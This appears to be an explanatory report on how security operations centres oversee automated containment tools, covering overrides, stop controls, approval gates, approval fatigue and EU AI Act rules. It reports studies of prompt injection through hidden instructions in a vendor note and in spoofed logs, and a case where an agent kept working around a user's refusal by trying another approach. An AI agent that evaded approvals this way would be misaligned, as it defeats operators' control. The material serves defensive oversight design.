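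Closing every alert from those hours that mentions a Google link would quickly clear the false alerts, but it could also close genuine ones, because attackers sometimes use Google links to disguise the address of a malicious page. A safer rule would close an alert only if the mistaken classification was the sole evidence, and would keep a list of the closed alerts so that analysts could reopen them together.

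### The CrowdStrike outage

In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its security software on Windows computers. No AI decision was involved. The update made computers crash, and many crashed again each time they started up. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by then it had affected about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate.

Reversing the change only required deleting one file. The earlier state was known, and no later changes conflicted with it. But many computers crashed before they could download the correction, so somebody had to start each one in a special recovery mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, that person often also needed a recovery key. At 15 minutes per machine, an organization with 2,000 affected computers would need 500 hours of work.

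An AI tool with permission to change many machines could cause the same kind of failure, for example by quarantining a file that Windows needs to start. The file would still be in quarantine, but the tool could not restore it remotely because the machine would not start. Testing the change on a few machines first, and checking that they restart and reconnect, would limit how many need repair by hand.

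A computer can also recover without waiting for instructions from the network. It could save its last working configuration on its own disk and restore it after two failed starts. The program that does this has to run before the component that might crash, and an attacker must not be able to trigger it to remove a security update.

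## How operators overrule or stop a tool

Suppose the tool isolates the laptop at 10:00. An analyst finds that the regular connections come from a legitimate update program and releases the laptop at 10:20. The program keeps contacting the same address, so the tool's rule still matches, and the tool isolates the laptop again at 10:21. The analyst undid the isolation but did not override the tool. An override is a person's decision that replaces the tool's and that the tool then follows.

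An override has to change what the tool does next as well as the state of the laptop. A permanent ban on isolating the laptop would go too far. If the laptop starts sending customer files to the address at 11:00, the tool should be free to act, because the analyst didn't know about that when releasing it. The override might therefore stop the tool only from isolating this laptop because of these connections, and only until the end of the day. The tool would then ignore another connection of the same kind, but it could respond to a new kind of event if it names that event in the alert.

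The tool could also leave the laptop online but disable the salesperson's account on the same evidence, which would lock the salesperson out because of a verdict the analyst had rejected. If the analyst rejects the verdict, the override should cover every action that depends on it. If the analyst accepts the verdict but wants to keep the laptop online during a client call, the tool should still be able to take other actions. The release form has to let the analyst choose between rejecting the verdict and only keeping the laptop online.

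Other software can also reverse a decision. Microsoft warns that a script that regularly enables all active employees' accounts could re-enable accounts that its Defender software disabled during an attack. Another tool could also reverse an analyst's override if the override is recorded in only one tool, so every tool that can isolate a laptop should check a shared list of overrides first.

Pending isolation orders cause a similar problem. If a laptop is offline when an analyst orders its isolation, Microsoft says Defender keeps trying for up to three days. If the analyst decides in the meantime that the laptop is harmless, they need a way to cancel the order, or the laptop may lose its connection as soon as its owner logs in. A SOC can test for repeated isolation by releasing a test machine while the activity that triggered the isolation continues.

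### Five powers

People can overrule a tool in five ways, and one sensible way for a SOC to assign them is as follows.

| Power | Who holds it | How fast it works | How long it lasts | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject one recommendation | The analyst on the alert | At once, because nothing has happened yet | Until new evidence appears | The recommendation and the reason for rejecting it |
| Reverse one action | Any analyst on duty | Seconds or minutes, if the machine is reachable | Until a person or tool repeats the action | Who reversed it, when, and whether it worked |
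| Exempt an asset | A security administrator, with the asset's owner | From the tool's next decision | Until a set expiry date | The owner, the reason and the date |
| Lower the tool's authority | The SOC manager | From the tool's next decision | Until the manager restores it | The old and new settings |
| Stop the tool | The senior analyst on duty, without asking anyone | Seconds | Until somebody deliberately restarts it | Every action in progress at that moment |

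A SOC needs all five because using the wrong one does harm. An analyst with only a stop button would have to switch off protection for every machine to free one laptop. Undoing actions one at a time is too slow when a tool malfunctions badly. If the tool wrongly isolates ten computers a minute and the analyst can release two, the number offline grows by eight a minute until somebody stops the tool.

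Designers need to define what stopping a containment tool does to waiting orders and to machines it has already isolated. Canceling the waiting orders is easy. Releasing every isolated machine would reconnect any that an attacker controls, but keeping them all isolated could leave healthy ones cut off, especially if the tool was going to release them after a few hours. It is probably best to keep the machines isolated, give an analyst a list of them, and run the timer that releases them in separate software that keeps working when the tool stops.

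### The controls in Microsoft Defender

Defender's automatic attack disruption is a useful test case because it acts without waiting for approval. According to Microsoft, Defender combines signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud applications into one incident, identifies the machines and accounts the attacker is using, and then contains them.

Microsoft runs new detectors in an audit mode before releasing them gradually, and its experts keep reviewing the results to keep precision at 99% or higher. This is a reasonable way to establish average precision, but an individual organization would find it hard to confirm the figure on its own network. Fifty correct containments in a row would still be compatible with a precision of 94%. The organization would need about 300 in a row to show with 95% confidence that precision was at least 99%.

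The five powers exist in Defender in the following forms.

| Power | In Defender | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Reject one recommendation | Reject a pending action. Attack disruption doesn't wait for this. | Staff with permission to handle pending actions |
| Reverse one action | "Undo" or "release" | For an isolated device, staff with the role for active remediation. For a contained user, a Global Administrator. |
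| Exempt an asset | Exclude a user, a device group or an internet address | A Security Administrator or higher |
| Lower the tool's authority | Change a device group's automation level | A Security Administrator or Global Administrator |
| Stop the tool | Opt out of attack disruption | Microsoft, after the customer opens a support case |

Operators have little time to object before Defender acts. Microsoft reports that during the attack on QNET, Defender selected isolation at 09:25:02 and completed it at 09:25:28. An analyst would have had 26 seconds to notice the selection, judge it and intervene. In practice, people can overrule an action this fast only by exempting the machine beforehand or releasing it afterwards.

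Defender makes its actions fairly easy to find. A disrupted incident has a yellow banner and a tag. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains that analysts can release a contained machine or disabled account by selecting it in the incident graph. They can also work from the Action center, which records who submitted each action, when they submitted it and whether it succeeded.

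The role needed to undo user containment is more of a problem. Microsoft says that a customer's security team can undo all automatic actions, but only a Global Administrator can release a contained user. Global Administrator is one of the most powerful roles in the system, and Microsoft advises customers to keep it for emergencies. At many organizations, an analyst who discovers a mistaken containment at night will have to wake someone who holds that role.

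#### An approval setting that doesn't cover containment

Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* lists five automation levels for a group of devices. "Full" lets Defender deal with threats by itself. Three "Semi" levels require approval for actions in core system folders, in all folders except temporary ones, or in all folders. The last level is "No automated response".

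Microsoft's configuration guide for Defender says that attack disruption can act without approval at the "Semi" levels. The description of the strictest "Semi" level could easily mislead a SOC manager, because it says that all remediation actions require approval. Only "No automated response" exempts a group of machines from attack disruption, and it also turns off automated investigation for them. Defender therefore has no level that investigates a group automatically but requires approval before containing a machine.

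To opt out of attack disruption altogether, a customer must open a support case that includes a brief explanation. Defender then takes no automated action but still sends alerts. A support case may be adequate for a considered policy decision, but it is a poor way to stop the tool in an emergency. An administrator who can't wait could set every device group to "No automated response", but would probably also have to exclude user accounts, because Defender can disable those without acting on a device.

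#### The case for and against exclusions

Microsoft advises against exclusions because they weaken protection against sophisticated, high-impact attacks. When Defender can't contain a machine, an attacker can keep using it until a person responds. A Microsoft spokesperson told CSO Online (*Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint*, 2026) that even a few extra minutes can have a significant business impact. But the spokesperson also cited exclusions as one way customers keep control, and recommended using them selectively instead of opting out.

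Exclusions are needed because some machines can't be offline even briefly. trackr.live's blog analysis, *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*, gives as examples a tablet in an operating room, a workstation on a trading floor and an executive's laptop. It argues that the business should draw up the exclusion list, because the SOC can't judge alone how much harm an interruption would do.

If 99% of isolations are correct, exempting a machine is better only when a mistaken isolation does more than 99 times as much harm as a correct one prevents. A correct isolation may prevent little harm, because an analyst still receives the alert about an exempt machine, and isolation prevents only what an attacker would do before the analyst responds. With an analyst always on duty, the tablet could meet the condition during an operation. The executive's laptop probably wouldn't, since it holds valuable information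 and its owner can usually borrow another one.

The automatic device isolation that Microsoft previewed in May 2026 makes this choice more important. Defender could already contain a suspicious device by having other protected computers block traffic to and from it. Isolation works on the device itself, so it also protects a laptop in a café, where no other protected computers are nearby. Microsoft limits isolation to workstations. If an attacker compromises a domain controller, Defender instead blocks certain types of traffic in certain directions and leaves the server running.

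Selective isolation offers a similar compromise for workstations. It keeps chosen programs and destinations reachable, so the tablet could stay connected to the hospital's patient records while losing the rest of the network. This is often better than a full exclusion. But trackr.live points out that automatic isolation follows the same rules administrators wrote for manual isolation, so a broad rule from years ago could leave an attacker with a working connection.

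### When the tool locks out its own administrators

Operators can't use an override if they can't log in. Enriquez (2026) warns in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* that an attacker could trigger automated containment to lock an organization out of its own systems. CSO Online reports that Enriquez tested Defender in a laboratory network with 18 accounts, and that the automated response disabled all of them, including the domain administrator's, and left the domain inaccessible.

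The test shows that a high confidence threshold doesn't by itself keep enough administrators logged in to undo the damage. It used one small network, so it can't show how likely such an attack is or how many accounts it would affect at a real company. Microsoft declined to comment on the research and said that customers can reverse automated responses at any time, but the local administrator in the test network could not have done so with the disabled account.

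Operators also have to recognize that the tool made a change before they can overrule it. Enriquez describes a 2025 incident in which an employee entered a password on a phishing site. Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts did not realize these changes were automatic and first thought the attacker was spreading through the network. They escalated the incident to security leaders before discovering the cause. A SOC that makes this mistake might respond by disabling more accounts.

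Enriquez calls for safeguards based on users' privileges and for limits on the whole system. One such limit would require a person's approval before the tool disables more than five accounts in an hour. In the laboratory, this would have kept 13 of the 18 accounts active. But if an attacker really had taken over all 18, those 13 would have stayed under the attacker's control until somebody responded. A separate rule against disabling the last working administrator account would have a smaller drawback, because it would leave only one account at risk.

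The override path must not depend on any account or network that the tool can disable. A SOC can check this by listing everything an analyst needs to release a machine.

| What the analyst needs | How the tool could take it away | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| An account with permission to undo | It disables the account. | An emergency account exempt from the tool's actions |
| A second way to prove identity | It disables the account behind the login app. | A hardware key in a safe |
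| A working computer | It isolates the computer. | A spare computer that the tool doesn't manage |
| A route to the control page | It cuts off the office or VPN connection. | A separate mobile connection |
| A way to reach the isolated machine | The machine loses contact with the security service. | A tested release procedure that works on the machine itself |

The SOC has to exclude the emergency account explicitly, even if the account is in a different login system, because Defender can disable accounts in both a company's own directory and Microsoft's cloud directory. Microsoft is also previewing support for accounts managed by Okta and Amazon. The exclusion is worth making despite Microsoft's general advice against exclusions.

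An account that the tool can't disable is also a valuable target for attackers. Ideally, it could release machines and users but do nothing else. In Defender, however, the account must be a Global Administrator to release a contained user, so an attacker who stole it could do much more. The SOC can reduce this risk by keeping the password and hardware key offline, using the account only for these releases, and having every login trigger a phone call to two people. The SOC should also practice using the account, for example by disabling a test administrator and asking the person on call to restore access.

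### What the tool should learn from an override

Overruling the tool can improve its later verdicts. But the same click can mean different things, as when an analyst releases a laptop that the tool has isolated.

| Reason for the release | What should change in the tool |
|---|---|
| The connections come from an approved update program. | It should treat that program's connections to that address as harmless. |
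| The laptop was infected, and the SOC has cleaned it. | Nothing, because the verdict was right. |
| The salesperson needs the laptop for a client call. | Perhaps the timing of isolation, but not the verdict. |
| The suspicious address had belonged to a different laptop. | The step that matches addresses to machines. |

If the tool recorded all four as false positives, it would learn from three wrong labels. The release form should therefore ask analysts to choose a reason from a short list. A long form might discourage them from objecting at all, as with the typing in the experiment by Beck and colleagues.

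Overrides also give a one-sided picture of the tool's mistakes. Analysts see the machines that the tool isolates, but rarely look at those it clears. In the university study, nearly all of the analysts' changes made the verdict less severe. A tool that learned only from these changes would become more lenient. To balance this, the SOC could also train it on missed attacks found in random samples of closed alerts.

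Mistaken overrides can be very harmful even when most overrides are right. Suppose analysts correctly dismiss all 198 false alerts in the earlier example, but also dismiss 10 of the 95 real attacks. About 95% of their 208 dismissals are right, but if the tool turns each dismissal into a lasting rule, 10 of those rules hide attacks already under way.

How many alerts a rule hides depends on its scope. Suppose the analyst was wrong about the laptop, and the external address does belong to an attacker, who later infects 12 more laptops. If the override covered only the first laptop, the tool can still raise 12 alerts. If it covered the address, the tool raises none, and it receives no corrections because nobody sees the alerts that would have revealed the mistake. ISACA, an association for IT governance and security professionals, lists "false feedback loops" among the risks of autonomous defense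 without human oversight, but a human decision can also start one, as it does in this case.

A SOC can limit the damage by keeping overrides as separate, dated entries instead of immediately retraining the tool on them. An administrator can delete an entry, but removing the influence of one mistaken example from a trained model is much harder. The tool can also keep evaluating the activity that an override covers and record the alerts it would have raised. If the entry for the external address normally hides alerts from one laptop and suddenly hides them from 13, the tool should flag the entry for an analyst to review. If the override proves to be a mistake, the SOC can use that record to find and reopen every alert it hid.

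### Article 14 and critical infrastructure

The EU's AI Act requires several of these powers for high-risk AI systems. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, or decide not to use it in a particular situation. They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The provider can build these measures into the system or identify measures for the organization using it to implement. The oversight should suit the system's risks and degree of autonomy.

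Article 14's requirement about awareness of automation bias applies particularly to systems that give people information or recommendations. The article doesn't define a safe state for a security tool or require an override to last. If an analyst released a laptop from isolation and the tool isolated it again a minute later, the analyst would literally have reversed the tool's output, but it would be hard to argue that the analyst could effectively oversee the tool.

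Most security tools will probably not have to meet these requirements. AI used in critical infrastructure is high-risk if it serves as a safety component, for example by monitoring water pressure. According to the AI Act's preamble, components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*). A tool could still be high-risk for another reason, such as being part of a regulated product.

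The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page applies this to an AI system that monitors an electricity grid's communication networks for attacks. This system is not high-risk, but it only alerts security staff and operates independently of the equipment that controls the grid. A tool that could isolate a grid control computer would differ on both points. Its provider could still argue that its sole purpose was cybersecurity, but isolating the computer by mistake might interfere with the power supply.

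The European Parliament and Council's 2026 amendment, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, gives more weight to the provider's account of what a system is for. A system has a safety function if the provider determines that its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. The draft guidelines limit the critical-infrastructure category to organizations that governments have designated as critical entities, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). The same tool could therefore be high-risk at one power company and not at another.

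The requirements for critical infrastructure do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that the amendment moved their start from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. McCann FitzGerald explains that high-risk systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

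The Commission's guidance relies heavily on human decisions to keep risks low. One of its examples is an AI system that warns a grid control center about possible outages. The Commission does not consider this system high-risk, partly because it can't act by itself, and says a wrong warning would not create an outage. But the system gives people warnings, and Article 14 emphasizes automation bias for that kind of system. An operator who trusts a false warning might reroute electricity unnecessarily, and one who relies on the system to detect every problem might miss an outage it failed to predict.

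## Approval before action, and review after it

An approval gate stops a workflow until an authorized person accepts or rejects a specific action. This lets an analyst object before a healthy laptop goes offline. But each stop delays the response to a real attack and takes up an analyst's time, so a SOC has to decide which actions should require approval.

### One request for the laptop

A request to isolate the laptop might look like this, with invented details.

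| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Action and target | Isolate LT-2207 (device ID 7F3A) and no other machine. |
| Evidence | 60 connections in an hour to an address that no other machine has contacted. The program has a valid signature. 15% chance of attack. Links to the log entries. |
| Expected disruption | One salesperson loses network access and has a client call at 11:00. |
| Undo plan | Release from the console. The SOC last tested this on the sales network in May. |
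| Expiry | 10:20. After that, the tool has to check the evidence again and send a new request. |
| Approver | The analyst on duty, by name. The shift lead gets the request after five minutes. |

*From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages*, the software company Elastic's guide to building approval gates, adds that the record should later show what the tool did and whether it worked. Elastic puts the gate immediately before the first step that increases the impact, so the tool can search logs without asking. If the tool requests approval only after an isolation, the analyst can only ratify what it has already done.

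The undo plan belongs in the request because isolating one laptop can be much riskier than isolating another. One may reconnect within a minute, while another may need a trip to the office. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle AI agents' permission requests, also suggests showing whether an action is recoverable, so that people don't treat all actions of one type as equally risky.

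### What an approval covers

Suppose an analyst approves isolating "the device at 10.0.4.17" at 10:05, and the network reassigns that address to another computer before the tool acts. The tool would then isolate the wrong computer. To prevent this, an approval should apply only to the exact action, device and settings shown on the screen. The tool should check these again just before acting and require a new approval if any have changed.

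The request also has to describe what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorizes whatever the script contains. A SOC tool's request to "run playbook 12" has the same problem if the playbook isolates a whole department.

Standing approvals, which also cover future actions, need similar limits. The AWS guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends tying each one to a specific command, pattern of settings or resource. It advises against approving every future action of a given type, because that removes human oversight of all such actions.

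Even an exact description of the next action can leave out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the filename is ordinary, so the analyst would need to know where the data came from to see the problem.

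The researchers tested four ways of presenting such requests on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer saw one kind of display and judged 12 requests, half of which violated the user's instructions.

| What the request showed | Violations approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact command | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
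| The command, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Whether organizing it also helped is less certain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference between the last two displays runs from about 20 points fewer violations approved to 4 points more.

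Better displays also led people to refuse more legitimate requests, which matters when violations are rare. If 10 of 1,000 requests were violations and people behaved as they did in the experiment, those using the best display would stop about 3 more violations than those using the plainest one, but would also refuse about 58 more legitimate requests. In a SOC, some of those refusals would leave an attacker connected.

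#### Silence and second approvers

AWS recommends passing the request to another reviewer if nobody answers in time, or falling back on a safe default, usually blocking the action. Elastic warns against ever treating silence as approval, and notes that its approval step waits forever unless the designer sets a time limit.

Blocking an action until someone approves it is a safe default for a payment, because the money stays where it is, but a delay in containment lets the attacker keep working. A SOC can write a rule in advance that lets the tool isolate a laptop if no analyst responds within five minutes. The log entry should then show that the tool acted under the rule, so that nobody later believes an analyst reviewed the evidence.

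A second approver helps most when the two people know different things. An analyst can judge the evidence that a domain controller is compromised, and the person who runs the login system knows what will stop working without that controller. If each would independently catch 60% of wrong proposals, together they would miss 16%, compared with 40% for one approver. The benefit shrinks if both see the same summary, as may have happened with the two-person flight crews.

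Two approvers also wrongly reject more proposals than one would. If each rejects 10% of sound proposals and either can stop the action, together they could reject 19%. The action also has to wait for the slower approver. Requiring two approvers is hard to justify for a laptop but may be worthwhile for a domain controller, particularly since an attacker who has stolen one analyst's account could not approve the action alone.

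### When to act first and review later

The choice depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the probability of attack, *D* the loss from waiting for approval if the attack is real, and *F* the cost of a wrongful action until somebody undoes it. Acting first does harm only when there is no attack, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Waiting does harm only when there is one, so its expected cost is *pD*. Acting first is better when

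*pD* > (1 − *p*)*F*,

which gives

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *D*).

Suppose wrongly isolating a salesperson's laptop loses half an hour of work, so *F* = 0.5, and an attacker who keeps using the laptop during the wait causes 20 hours of extra work, so *D* = 20. The threshold is 0.5/20.5, or 2.4%. At a 15% probability of attack, the tool should isolate the laptop first, because the expected loss is about 0.4 hours, compared with 3 hours if it waits.

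For the domain controller, suppose isolation locks out 2,000 people for an hour, so *F* = 2,000, and a short wait for approval costs 500 hours if the attack is real. The threshold is 2,000/2,500, or 80%. At a 15% probability of attack, acting first has an expected loss of 1,700 hours, and waiting has one of 75. (This threshold decides whether to act before a person looks, unlike the escalation threshold, which decides whether a person should look at all.)

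Faster undo lowers *F*. If *n* people lose access for *t* hours and *r* is the loss that undoing the action can't restore, then

*F* = *r* + *nt*.

With *r* = 0, the thresholds change as follows.

| Machine | Time until release | *F* | Act first above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 6 minutes | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| Laptop | 30 minutes | 0.5 | 2.4% |
| Laptop | 8 hours | 8 | 29% |
| Domain controller | 15 minutes | 500 | 50% |
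| Domain controller | 1 hour | 2,000 | 80% |

The tool should therefore wait for approval at a 15% probability of attack if the salesperson has to bring the laptop to an office the next day. A fast undo can't make up for permanent losses. If isolating the domain controller destroyed 1,000 hours of work, the threshold would be at least 67%, however quickly somebody ended the isolation.

*D* depends on how long approval takes. If nobody can approve isolating the domain controller until morning, the loss from waiting might be 20,000 hours instead of 500, and the threshold would fall to 9%. A SOC with nobody on call at night may therefore have to give its tool more authority or pay someone to be on call.

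#### Review after the action

When the tool isolates a laptop first, an analyst still has to review the isolation later. The estimate of half an hour of lost time assumes that this review happens within half an hour. If reviews take all day, *F* rises to 8 and the tool should have waited for approval. A SOC could therefore let the tool isolate laptops first only while the oldest unreviewed isolation is less than, say, 30 minutes old.

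The two queues should also be sorted differently. The most urgent approval requests are those with the highest expected damage from an attack. For completed isolations, reviewers should start with those most likely to be mistakes and most disruptive if they are. Sorting these by probability of attack would put the most likely mistakes last.

Elastic objects to asking people to approve actions that have already been taken. That objection applies if the reviewer can only click "acknowledged". In a useful review, the reviewer decides whether to release the laptop or keep it isolated, and can see what has happened since, such as whether the isolation worked and whether the salesperson has called.

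#### Where the formula fails

The formula treats each action separately, so it can be badly wrong when one error affects many machines. Suppose a faulty rule makes the tool isolate 500 healthy laptops at once. At half an hour each, they would lose 250 hours of work. But if the help desk can release only 30 an hour, the average laptop waits more than eight hours and the total loss is about 4,200 hours. The errors are also correlated, so if the first isolation was a mistake, the other 499 probably were too.

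Limiting how many machines the tool can isolate per hour, like the limit Enriquez proposes for disabled accounts, would contain this damage but slow the response to ransomware. When the tool reaches the limit and asks an analyst to approve more isolations, it should therefore show what the isolated machines have in common, since a shared software update suggests a different cause from a shared attacker's address.

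Uncertainty about *p* matters much more for the domain controller than for the laptop. The tool should isolate the laptop before review whether the true probability is 5% or 50%. For the domain controller, the decision changes between 75% and 85%, and few SOCs see enough attacks on domain controllers to know whether their tool can distinguish those probabilities. Enriquez also warns that attackers can raise *p* to trigger a containment.

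Finally, the formula assumes that the approver always decides correctly. Let *c* be the share of wrongful actions that the approver rejects. Waiting then costs *pD* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*F*, and the threshold falls to

*cF* / (*cF* + *D*).

At a 50% probability of attack, isolating the domain controller without prior approval has an expected loss of 1,000 hours. A perfect approver reduces this to 250. An approver who rejects only 14% of wrongful isolations raises it to about 1,110, because the delay adds losses and most wrongful isolations still go ahead.

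### Fifteen hours of requests a day

If a tool sends 300 requests a day and each takes three minutes to judge, reviewing them takes 15 hours, or almost a full shift for two analysts. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median time with the plainest display was 16 seconds per request. At that speed, one analyst could finish in about 80 minutes, but people using that display approved more than half of the violations.

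Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests with less and less attention as they accumulate. The largest published figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which asks users to approve many commands before it runs them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the requests, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. These rates alone don't show carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe.

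Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced the text of one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an analyst would. The decline over a session is also hard to interpret because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The figures therefore compare different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers. Anthropic published the results while making automated review the default, which gave it an interest in showing that people review poorly. Even so, 13.6% is so low that professionals could do several times better and still miss many dangerous actions.

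*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code in public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over a similar period, so a general increase in leniency does not explain the change.

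Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern, since reviewers have less to say about code that needs no changes. The study didn't measure code quality, so it can't rule this out.

People have long ignored warnings. Hossain and colleagues summarize research from 2010 to 2013 which found that few people read or understood the permission screens for phone apps, and that people accepted familiar-looking consent forms without much thought. It also found that how well browser warnings worked depended strongly on their design, so warning fatigue is not inevitable.

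People may also approve because rejecting seems pointless. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent carried on with a different approach, and the practitioner could no longer tell whether the agent respected the boundary. A SOC tool could respond to each rejection by stating what it will now avoid doing.

### Keeping approvers attentive

#### Fewer gates

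Under the act-first rule, most requests about laptops would never reach the approval queue. If 270 of the 300 daily requests concern laptops that analysts can quickly release, only 30 need approval, which takes an hour and a half at three minutes each. Reviewing the other 270 afterwards at the same pace would still take 13.5 hours, so the SOC saves time only if it reviews a sample or shortens each review.

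People who receive fewer approval requests don't necessarily review the remaining ones more carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group was asked to approve each action, another relied on an AI reviewer, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

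The rules reduced requests from 18 to 10.9 per person, but this group's blocking rate for excessive actions was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group asked about every action, and 14.5 points lower than that of the group with the AI reviewer. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

The three designs differed in several ways, so the result doesn't show that fewer requests caused the extra approvals. It does suggest that a SOC gains little protection from a policy that requires approval for most actions. If the tool should never wipe a server, forbidding that action works better than leaving the decision to a tired analyst.

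#### Batching

One approval can cover several actions. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a level of autonomy at which a person approves a plan and the AI then carries out its steps as a batch. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users may read plans more carefully, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with, such as the choice of method. The difference therefore doesn't show that they would catch dangerous actions more often.

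In a SOC, batching approvals works best when the actions have the same evidence and similar consequences. If 12 sales laptops contact the same suspicious address, an analyst can judge them together in a few minutes instead of 36. A domain controller in the same list would be easy to miss, so the tool should request approval for it separately. The batch approval should cover only the 12 listed laptops, so that a thirteenth needs a new request.

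#### Planted test cases

A SOC can measure how carefully analysts review proposals by adding false ones to the queue, such as one to isolate a healthy test machine based on evidence that plainly doesn't support it. If an analyst approves one, the system should do nothing except tell them about the mistake. Three a day would take the team nine minutes if each takes as long as a real request.

The results take time to become useful because a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If analysts catch 24 of 30 planted mistakes, their true catch rate could be from about 63% to 90%. The planted mistakes also have to resemble the tool's real ones, because analysts may learn to recognize obvious tests while still approving plausible errors. The SOC should prioritize real attacks over the tests and suspend the tests during a major incident.

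#### Asking for a judgment first

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people must think before accepting a recommendation. The best-known version asks people for their own answer before showing them the tool's. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites a 2021 paper by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that this reduces over-reliance on AI. It would also fit the results of the Microsoft trial, in which analysts who never saw the agent's verdict missed far fewer of the attacks it had wrongly cleared.

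An approval request makes it difficult for analysts to judge a case independently, because a request to isolate a laptop already reveals that the tool suspects an attack. The SOC would have to show the evidence first, ask what the analyst would do, and only then reveal the proposal. It would also have to include some machines that the tool considers healthy, or analysts would soon learn that the tool suspects every machine they are shown.

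If the extra step takes one minute, using it for all 300 requests would add five hours a day. It makes more sense for the few requests about servers, where an analyst who disagrees with the tool could prevent thousands of hours of disruption.

### Rules for allowing, blocking and escalating

A SOC can also use fixed rules to determine which actions need human approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which software first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person.

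*Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* (Addington, 2026) applies this idea to security response in a system called Agent-Lock. The AI agent can't act directly and must submit a record that names the action, the target, the supporting evidence with its source, and a rollback plan. If the action is to isolate a machine, the rollback plan is the command that releases it. A separate rule engine then checks the record against the organization's own data and allows, blocks or escalates the action.

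The checks include the following:

- Agent-Lock blocks disruptive actions against the most critical machines, such as domain controllers. It treats any machine missing from the inventory as critical.
- It requires evidence from a trusted source for actions with a high impact. It trusts a source less after the source's evidence proves wrong.
- It limits the number of disruptive actions per machine or account in a given period.
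- It escalates when the agent attempts more than three medium-risk actions within 60 seconds.
- It blocks sequences of actions that would cut the SOC off from its monitoring or login systems.

The limits on repeated actions address the weakness of the act-first formula, which would approve 500 laptop isolations one by one. However, Addington tested only the checks on individual actions, so how well the limits work is unknown.

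The test used 50 synthetic cases, with five runs each. Twenty represented real threats, and in the other 30 a disruptive response would have been a mistake. Ten of those 30 contained hidden instructions to the agent, and five had spoofed logs that implicated internal machines. Without Agent-Lock, an agent based on the older model GPT-4 responded correctly to 98% of the threats but took harmful or incorrect actions in 14% to 22% of the other cases, depending on the type of case. With Agent-Lock, it took none and still responded correctly to 94% of the threats.

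The rules refused 6% of valid actions. Whether that refusal rate is worthwhile depends on the losses in the act-first formula, since each refusal could leave an attacker connected. There were no failures in the 30 cases that tested for harmful actions, but with so few cases, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%.

Addington also reports that 8 of the 10 hidden instructions succeeded when Agent-Lock didn't check the source of the evidence, and none did when it checked. The 8 in 10 figure is hard to reconcile with the main results, in which an agent with no checks went wrong in only 22% of the cases with hidden instructions or spoofed logs.

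Addington proves that Agent-Lock never lets the agent disrupt a critical machine, provided that the inventory is correct, the attacker has altered at most one log record per decision, and each action does only what it is supposed to do. The proof is short because the rule forbids all disruptive actions on critical machines. But the rule therefore also blocks these actions on a domain controller that an attacker has actually taken over. Under the act-first formula, a person should decide in that case, so escalating the proposal would be better than blocking it.

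#### The Security Autonomy Matrix

*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) focuses on who grants this authority and when it ends. Its matrix has one row for each kind of security work. Each row records how independently the AI may act, who answers for it, which actions a person must approve or can reverse, what harm remains possible, and what would reopen the decision.

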